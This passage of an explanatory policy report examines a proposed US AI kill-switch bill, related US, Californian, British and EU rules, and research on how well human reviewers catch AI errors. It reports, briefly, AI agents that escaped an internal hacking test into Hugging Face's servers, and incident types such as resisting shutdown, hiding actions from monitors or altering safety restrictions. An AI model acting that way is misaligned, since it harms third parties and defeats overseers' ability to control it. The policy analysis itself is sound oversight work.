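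The revenue condition could exclude the newest models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the condition applies to each model separately, Anthropic would have had no duties for Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest. If it applies to all of a company's large models together, sales of older models would also count. The Department of Homeland Security could settle this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. Each update must consider how developers release their models' weights, which matters because a developer that only publishes weights for download may not be offering a hosted service.

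A company that meets the conditions would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce outputs
- end users' access
- suspend accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down

The list doesn't mention training, and the bill doesn't require anyone to test these abilities. Unless the department adds a test in its rules, a company whose switch doesn't work might still formally comply.

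The department must also consider requiring graduated responses when there is credible evidence that an incident may happen. A company might slow the system down, give it less computing power, disable one capability, or move users to a backup or an earlier version. But the department only has to consider such a requirement, so its final rules could omit it.

### Triggers, orders and appeals

The department could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

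- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

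Only the second kind of incident requires actual harm, so the department could sometimes act before a disaster. The fourth kind is very broad. The bill's open-ended list of examples includes a system that gains access to its own weights or changes its safety restrictions without permission. An AI sales agent that offers customers unauthorised discounts is arguably pursuing an unintended goal too. The main protection against absurd uses is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

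The department must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company must then preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. It must do these things "as soon as practicable", but the bill sets no deadline for the stop itself. The department must then verify compliance, for example through an audit or an on-site inspection. Such a check could have been useful in July, when OpenAI needed nine days after its first containment to find the last copy of its research model, although inspectors would have depended largely on OpenAI's own records.

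A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department then has five days to answer, and the request fails if it doesn't. The order meanwhile stays in force, so a company that received one by mistake could spend a week offline before the department replied. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. For a company that earns $500 million a year, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in roughly $137 million a day, so it might find the fine cheaper than shutting down. The department must also hold a hearing before imposing a fine, and small violations carry no penalty if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. A lawsuit by the Attorney General is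 probably a more effective threat against the largest companies, because defying a court has consequences beyond a daily fine.

### Whether the bill covers the Hugging Face breach

When the sponsors announced the bill, they cited the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. It is unclear whether the bill would have applied. The bill counts only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The agents were taking part in an internal hacking evaluation, and OpenAI had not released the main model involved. Broadband Breakfast lists both facts as reasons to doubt that the bill covers such a case. The testing exclusion was already in the bill's July 13 text, three days before Hugging Face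 disclosed the attack, so the drafters were probably not thinking of this case.

The government could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that by July 11 the agents were inside the production servers of a company that had not agreed to any test. It could also argue that "outside" refers to where the conduct takes place, even if the agents started in a test.

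OpenAI could reasonably reply that the bill requires a controlled environment only in its definition of red-teaming. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a test that gets out of control may still be structured. OpenAI also said that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", so it could claim that hacking was the intended goal and only the target was wrong. These arguments would weaken a case based on loss of control, but not one based on agents hiding their actions from monitors.

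How the third-party condition applies is also arguable. Broadband Breakfast describes the systems covered by the bill as those that companies offer to third parties. In the July 13 print, however, that condition is part of the definition of a covered company, and the definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing. Because OpenAI sells access to other large models, the government could argue that OpenAI is a covered company and that its unreleased model, if it was expensive enough to develop, is a covered system. OpenAI could answer that the company definition refers to "such technology" throughout, which suggests that the model it sells and the model that misbehaves must be the same. Asianet Newsable reports that the sponsors named GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that escaped. If OpenAI was already selling a model that took part, the third-party condition is a smaller obstacle,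 but the question about the previous year's revenue remains.

The government's reading of "outside" seems closer to what the sponsors want, but a court could adopt either reading. Congress could remove the ambiguity by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

Even with better wording, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. The bill would then have given OpenAI 15 days to report the incident to the department, and it doesn't require a company to tell the victim. An order might still have sped up the search for remaining copies.

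The sponsors also cited Fable 5, which fits the bill's criteria even less well. Researchers got around the model's safeguards, but as far as is publicly known, the model didn't resist a shutdown, hide anything from monitors or cause large losses, so the department would probably have had no power to stop it under the bill.

### Other bills in Congress

Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The table shows the latest reported status of the main US measures.

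| Measure | Who could order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | In a House committee on November 26 |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A sponsor was rewriting it on December 1 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Only the company | Fast passage failed on September 16, with no later vote reported |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody, as it only sets standards | Still a proposal on November 18 |
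| California's shutdown proposal | State officials | Needs legislation, and legislators return on December 7 |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | In force |

The FRONTIER Act would give the government a wider power in some respects. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if this "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This wording covers unreleased models and allows an order before anything has gone wrong. But the risk has to be catastrophic, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

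As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding substantive duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. One of its two main sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

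Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require companies that sell advanced models in the United States to build a kill switch, but would let them decide whether to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Paul's concern about breadth is reasonable, but a threshold like the $100 million in Lieu's bill would exclude most such software. The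 Senate never voted, so we can't tell from this how much support the bill has.

Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. The standards would call for several layers of security, so that one failure doesn't leave an organisation exposed. They would not give anyone the power to order a shutdown, though good standards could make such an order less necessary.

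President Trump can veto any of these bills that Congress passes, although Democrats will control both chambers from January. He has dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

### California

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made the largest developers build kill switches, submit to outside safety audits and face clearer liability for harm. In 2025 he signed a compromise, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the new law as a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control.

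According to the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it.

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to reconsider some of the ideas he had vetoed. His order only asked for recommendations by November 16, though news reports called it a kill-switch order. The resulting report proposes letting state officials halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that a shutdown order would take effect immediately,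 though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

California's proposal would let officials act earlier than Lieu's bill would, and it sets clearer limits on what they can do. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system itself. Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down, which Lieu's bill doesn't require, and report critical incidents within 48 hours.

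The value of a demonstration depends on who checks it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The panel that advised on the report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself and revoke the licences of those who aren't independent or competent enough.

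### The British objection

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The headline of Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) quotes the argument that Britain would still be exposed to superintelligent systems created in the United States. A power to switch off data centres in Britain would indeed leave American ones running.

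However, the same objection applies to nearly every national safety law, and it doesn't make a local power useless. If a dangerous agent were running on British servers, a minister with this power could stop that copy without the operator's agreement. How much this would help depends on how many of the relevant servers are in Britain.

### Promises to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The commitments are voluntary and contain no penalties.

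A company can also withdraw a promise to pause. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it revised that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company may reasonably doubt that pausing alone makes the world safer if less careful rivals continue. But if every company reasons this way, none will stop first, so companies can't easily make such a promise credible without a law that also binds their competitors.

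SB 53 gives some promises legal force. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, large developers must comply with the safety framework they publish, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties if they break the law. The state could therefore seek penalties against a developer that ignored a firm commitment in its framework to stop at a certain level of risk. The threat of penalties also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks or to remove a commitment before it becomes inconvenient.

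### Arguments for and against a government power

The main argument for letting officials decide is that they can take all the harm into account, including the part a company wouldn't have to pay for. They may also know about similar incidents at other companies.

But officials have incentives too, since they don't lose the revenue when a service goes offline. In the earlier example without a fallback, stopping was worthwhile once the probability of a malfunction exceeded 20 percent. An official who counts all of the harm but only half the loss from stopping would act above 10 percent, and so cause more needless shutdowns. Lieu's bill does little about this. The department must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, but the clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat this duty. A requirement to use the least restrictive measure, as in California's proposal,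 would help protect hospitals and other users that can't easily do without a model.

The risk of misuse is greater when a government is already in conflict with a company. In March 2026, three months before the Fable 5 order, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Anthropic wanted safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Outsiders can't tell from this dispute whether the June order was retaliation.

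This partly supports passing a statute. Lieu's bill would require a finding that a specific kind of incident had occurred, a report to Congress and a route to court. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic got much less than that in June. But the bill leaves export controls in place, so an administration that couldn't meet the bill's conditions could still use the older power. If Congress wants the safeguards to matter, it should also limit the use of export controls to shut down models for domestic users.

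Officials may also refuse to use the power when they should. The Homeland Security secretary serves a president who wants AI companies to move faster, which is part of Newsom's case for giving California its own shutdown power. A second authority makes it more likely that somebody will act, but it can also make mistakes, and companies might receive conflicting instructions.

FindLaw doubts that anyone could shut down an uncontrollable system that has already escaped. Lieu's bill lets the department investigate abroad where the law allows, but doesn't give it control of foreign servers or downloaded weights.

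Despite those limits, a legal power can do things that a technical switch can't. It can require a company to build a switch that it would otherwise have put off, let somebody with no revenue at stake decide when to use it, and have inspectors check that everything is off. It doesn't give officials a way to notice a malfunction that the company has missed, and it is too slow for some incidents. For harm as fast as the deletion at PocketOS, a law can help only by requiring automatic limits beforehand.

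## How human review is set up

Human review lets a person correct individual decisions while the system keeps running, whereas a shutdown order takes the whole system offline, including whatever it was doing well. How much harm the reviewer can prevent depends on whether and when a decision reaches them.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | When the person acts | What she can prevent | What escapes even a perfect reviewer |
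|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (human in the loop) | Before an output takes effect | All harm from that output | Actions that need no approval |
| Supervision (human on the loop) | While the system acts | Further harm once she intervenes | Harm done before then |
| Review of a sample | Usually afterwards | Repeats of an error she finds | Errors outside the sample |
| Review of uncertain cases | Before those outputs take effect | Harm from those outputs | Errors the system was confident about |
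| Review on appeal | After someone complains | Lasting harm to that person | Errors nobody contests |

Approval offers the most protection, but every decision has to wait for the reviewer. Supervision avoids the wait but works only if harm builds up slowly, because the supervisor, like the operator of an emergency stop, has to intervene in time.

Reviewing a sample of cases takes little work, but the EDPS points out that the harm may already have happened by the time a reviewer finds an error, and that people outside the sample may have no way to get a mistake corrected. Sampling is more useful for measuring how often the system errs than for correcting individual errors.

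Reviewing only the decisions that people appeal misses even more errors. Suppose a lender's system wrongly rejects ten people and wrongly accepts ten others. The people it accepted have no reason to appeal. If three of the rejected people appeal and the reviewer corrects 60 percent of the errors she sees, she fixes about two of the 20 errors.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000, catches 60 percent of the wrong ones, and overturns 3 percent of the 980 correct ones. She fixes 12 errors but introduces about 29 new ones, so the total rises from 20 to about 37.

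Review reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × false-override rate

In this example the left side is 0.012 and the right side is 0.029. Even if the reviewer caught every error, the left side would be only 0.020. At her actual catch rate, she would break even with a system that was wrong about 4.8 percent of the time, and she would make any more accurate system worse. An employer that buys a better tool should therefore check whether its old review process still helps.

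The condition assumes that reversing a wrong decision makes it right. That holds for yes-or-no decisions, but a reviewer who notices that a benefit payment is wrong may replace it with another wrong amount. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checking in the US food-aid programme SNAP, varied how often reviewers corrected the real errors that AI had flagged. Reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target when reviewers corrected all of these errors, and 17 when they corrected 60 percent.

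A reviewer can also object too readily. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell wrong decisions from right ones and how suspicious she must be before she objects. The share of errors a reviewer catches is therefore a poor measure of skill on its own, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error (*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, 2026).

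That paper models the evidence about each case as a bell curve, which narrows as the reviewer's skill or the number of inspection steps increases. Applying the model to the example gives these results:

| Reviewer | Catches | Wrongly overturns | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 3% | 37 |
| Same skill, but objects only when surer | 27% | 0.3% | 18 |
| Equally cautious, with twice the evidence | 61% | 0.3% | 11 |

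The cautious reviewer catches fewer than half as many errors as before, but she is the one who makes the system slightly better. To improve it much further, she needs better evidence, which usually means more time for each case.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If they aren't, each side of the condition has to include a cost:

error rate × catch rate × cost of a missed error > (1 − error rate) × false-override rate × cost of a wrongful override

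The original reviewer fixes 12 errors and creates about 29, so, leaving aside her pay, her work is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a wrongful override. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are scans that a system has marked clear, and 20 of those patients have a tumor. The reviewer calls back 12 of them for a second scan, along with about 29 healthy people. Most hospitals would accept that trade, but a bank might not accept blocking 29 legitimate payments to stop 12 small frauds.

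### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

Many systems produce a confidence score with each output. A company can let decisions with high scores take effect automatically and send the rest to a person. Suppose it sends the 100 lowest-scoring of the 1,000 decisions to the original reviewer, who still catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly overturns 3 percent of correct decisions.

| What the reviewer sees | Errors she fixes | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
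|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All 1,000 decisions | 12 | 29 | 37 |
| 100 doubtful decisions, 15 of them wrong | 9 | 3 | 14 |
| 100 doubtful decisions, 2 of them wrong | 1 | 3 | 22 |

If the doubtful cases contain 15 of the 20 errors, reviewing only those cases takes a tenth of the work and produces a much better result than reviewing everything. Their error rate is 15 percent, well above the reviewer's break-even point of 4.8 percent.

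In the last row, the system makes errors with high confidence. The cases it flags as uncertain are no more likely to be wrong than a random selection, 18 errors take effect without review, and the reviewer does slightly more harm than good. This can happen when a system is used in a situation its developers didn't prepare it for. The EDPS gives the example of a Tesla in autopilot mode that crashed in 2016, killing a person, after it failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A system that doesn't detect the truck can't flag any uncertainty about it. Even a system that registers uncertainty won't hand over to a person unless its designers have built in a way to do so.

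Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach a reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of cases for one system and 29.6 percent for the other. A likely explanation is that the second system's uncertainty estimates predicted its errors better.

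A statistical method called conformal prediction can make the routing more rigorous. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that this improved the joint accuracy of the person and the system on some tasks. But the 95 percent is an average over cases like those used to calibrate the system, so it offers little assurance about unfamiliar ones.

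A simpler precaution is to have a person also check some of the confident decisions. In the last row, 2 percent of the 900 confident decisions are wrong. A reviewer who checks a random batch of 50 has about a 45 percent chance of catching at least one error, and is almost certain to catch one after ten such batches. In the SNAP simulation, when the AI flagged a smaller share of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brought the total to 25.

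The reviewer's catch rate may also depend on the cases she gets. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition, reviewers' catch rate for false matches fell by more than half at the strictest security setting. The algorithm made fewer mistakes at that setting, but those it did make were harder for people to spot.

### Whether the staff have time

The required staff time is the number of cases multiplied by the minutes each one takes. If 1,000 decisions a day need six minutes each, review takes 100 hours a day. If each person spends six hours a day reviewing, the company needs 17 reviewers. If it has only three, each case gets 65 seconds. Sending only 100 cases a day to people reduces the work to ten hours, which two people can manage.

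The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS notes that it takes less time to confirm that a picture shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows a traffic offence. Reviewers also spend time on false flags and on corrections that fail.

If decisions have to wait for approval, even a small staff shortage creates a large backlog. Suppose each case takes six minutes to review, and the company has 90 hours of staff time for 100 hours of work each day. It falls behind by 100 cases a day, or 2,000 in a month of 20 working days. The company can then hire people, send fewer cases to review, or let reviewers speed up. Speeding up avoids both the immediate expense of hiring and a cut in the number of cases reviewed, but it probably lowers the catch rate.

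### What a reviewer needs

The arithmetic takes the catch rate as given. Sterz and colleagues examine what a person needs in order to reduce risk at all, and propose the four conditions on which the EDPS later based its own list:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work provides only what they call a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the system, the risk and the effects of intervening.
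- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. A person who is exhausted, or whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander, may lack this.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A reviewer who never received the information she needed is therefore not to blame for missing an error. This supports the EDPS's warning against making reviewers scapegoats for a badly designed process.

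The conditions are most useful for finding out why a review fails. An HR manager who must both invite the best candidates and watch for unfairness may face a conflict if correcting the unfairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Her intentions then no longer fit the job of watching for unfairness. A recruiter who sees the tool's score first may notice mainly the evidence that agrees with it, which reduces her epistemic access. She can avoid this by recording her own judgment before seeing the score.

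A reviewer who has to explain her decisions may look more carefully. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, agreeing with it becomes easier than disagreeing. Requiring a brief reason for approvals as well would remove that imbalance, though it would take more time.

The EDPS replaces self-control with agency, which shifts attention from the reviewer's state of mind to her employer. An alert reviewer may still approve a bad decision because she fears the consequences of overriding it. So most of the EDPS's recommendations are for organisations, including enough time per case, decent working conditions, and training that exposes reviewers to real system failures. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds ideas from research on job design, such as giving reviewers a chance to master the work and to see that it matters.

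One of the EDPS's examples, Threat Image Projection, inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether she found them. This keeps her alert. It also lets her employer measure what share of them she catches, because the employer knows where the fakes are. A lender could test its reviewers the same way, using invented loan files.

Such measurements matter because Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power, knowledge or self-control a reviewer needs. A conscientious, well-informed reviewer with full authority could still increase the number of errors from 20 to 37.

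### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

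- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list. The powers to override and stop provide causal power, and the duties on understanding provide epistemic access. The list covers little about intentions and leaves out the system's input. A recruiter who can't see that a tool misread an applicant's dates of employment has little chance of spotting the resulting error.

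Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in camera footage by her face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer confirms 40 percent of false matches and 97 percent of true ones. If the two judge independently, both confirm 16 percent of the false matches and 94 percent of the true ones. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer knows the first one's verdict and tends to follow it.

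The double verification rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In those fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the protection where people need it most.

Requiring two people to agree can also improve ordinary review. In the example with 20 errors, if two independent reviewers had to agree before overriding a decision, they would fix about seven errors and add about one. The total would fall to 14.

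### The deployer's duties and the new dates

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers must tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

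These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment adopted in July postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason. It also weakens a general duty on AI literacy, under which companies had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI and now have to take measures to support this. The separate requirement that reviewers of high-risk systems have the necessary training remains.

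### Whether the duty on automation bias is enforceable

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias appears to be the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see several obstacles to enforcing it.

The Act places the duty on the provider, but the deployer controls many causes of automation bias, including workload and working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty for the causes they control. They also argue that a provider can't meet its duty with only a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Both conclusions are plausible, but the Act doesn't state either.

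Proving a violation is harder. A reviewer who approved one wrong rejection may have trusted the tool too much or simply misjudged the file. Showing such bias usually takes many decisions, and recreating the review as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material and check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

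An expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Suppose a provider promises that its hiring tool will meet the four-fifths rule. The tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, a ratio of 0.75. The reviewer accepts this result. She may have deferred to the tool, or she may have reasonably concluded that a difference of one person proves nothing.

Planted test cases would avoid part of this problem, because the employer knows the right answer in advance. If reviewers catch 70 percent of planted errors without the tool's recommendation and 30 percent with it, the recommendation is probably influencing them. Planted cases work for factual errors, but less well for disputes about what is fair.

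A provider that fears penalties could also make reviewers too distrustful of the system, for instance by displaying a warning with every output. Reviewers would then override correct decisions more often, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. That would be more useful than a fixed warning text, though companies would be less certain about what they have to do.

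### Laws on automated decisions

Data-protection law restricts decisions made without human review. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on consent.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling, a score can count as an automated decision if the decision to grant or refuse a loan rested decisively on it, even though a bank employee had the power to decide otherwise. A company could therefore comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under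 the GDPR.

The UK has loosened its version of this rule, in effect replacing review beforehand with review on appeal for many decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant automated decisions as long as people are told about them, can contest them, and can get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no meaningful human involvement, so a signature alone shouldn't count as human review.

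In 2026 California's legislature passed a narrower rule for the workplace, SB 947, and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom. He had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, calling its rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The new bill would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Employers that rely primarily on them would have to meet requirements on human review, notice and access to data, as CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains. The reviewer would have to "review and corroborate" the decision, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026).

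Suppose a warehouse's software gives a worker a low productivity score, and a manager signs the dismissal without looking at anything else. Under the GDPR, this would probably be an automated decision, because the score was decisive. It would probably be one in the UK too, because the manager wasn't meaningfully involved, but it could be lawful if the worker can contest it and have a person reconsider it. Under California's bill, the manager would have to corroborate the score, presumably by looking for other evidence, such as shift records showing whether the worker's scanner was broken that week.

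## How well people catch AI errors

California's bill would require managers to corroborate a worker's productivity score. A manager has usually seen the score before she looks for other evidence, so she may interpret that evidence as supporting it. This would be automation bias, the over-reliance on a machine's output that Article 14 is meant to make reviewers aware of. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that aviation researchers described this bias first and that others later documented it among doctors using decision-support software.

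### Two errors and their opposite

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a recruiter rejects a good applicant because the tool gave her a low score. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumor that the software left unmarked. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion. Making reviewers more suspicious can reduce automation bias but increase algorithmic aversion, so a useful experiment has to measure both.

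According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias to people's limited attention in a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. People give less attention to tasks a machine seems to be handling, and a heavier workload leaves even less for checking.

A long record of accuracy has a similar effect. Suppose a tool is wrong about one file in 600 and a reviewer checks 30 files a day. She comes across an error about once a month, and her checking changes nothing on the other 599 files. Her trust is reasonable on average, but it is just as high on the file where the tool is wrong. Language models may make this worse because their fluent explanations make their advice more believable, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

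### Wrong suggestions on medical images

In the best-known recent experiment, reported by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

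| Radiologists | Number | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares how the radiologists did with correct and incorrect suggestions, so it doesn't show how well they would have done without any. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70 percent. If the rates in the table apply to those 40, the very experienced radiologists rated about 71 percent correctly and the inexperienced ones about 62 percent, so the inexperienced group would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

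The suggestions did not come from a real product, and a tool that is wrong 30 percent of the time would be unusually poor. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice for reasons like these. A better tool would make fewer errors, but radiologists might trust it more and miss a larger share of them.

A pilot study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, published in July 2026, measured omission errors, which people make when an AI tool fails to flag a problem and they miss it too. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 mammography cases without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without the tool to 39 percent with it.

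Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers looked at these images slightly less often, and for slightly less time, when they used the tool. Their total fixation time fell by only about a tenth, while their detection rate fell by nearly half. They probably looked at some of the tumors and, with no mark on the image, decided there was nothing to report.

In the 14 cases without cancer where the tool had wrongly marked something, readers correctly cleared 39 percent with the tool, up from 21 percent without it. They may have become more reluctant to report anything, which would explain part of both results. The study is also small, the unaided round always came first, and 40 of the 60 cases had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening.

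False alarms can still mislead less experienced people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23 percent of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63 percent without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable either way. Each group gave only 30 ratings per condition, but the result is plausible, because an expert can examine the spot that a false alarm marks and dismiss it, whereas a miss leaves no mark to prompt a closer look.

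### Biased advice in hiring and lending

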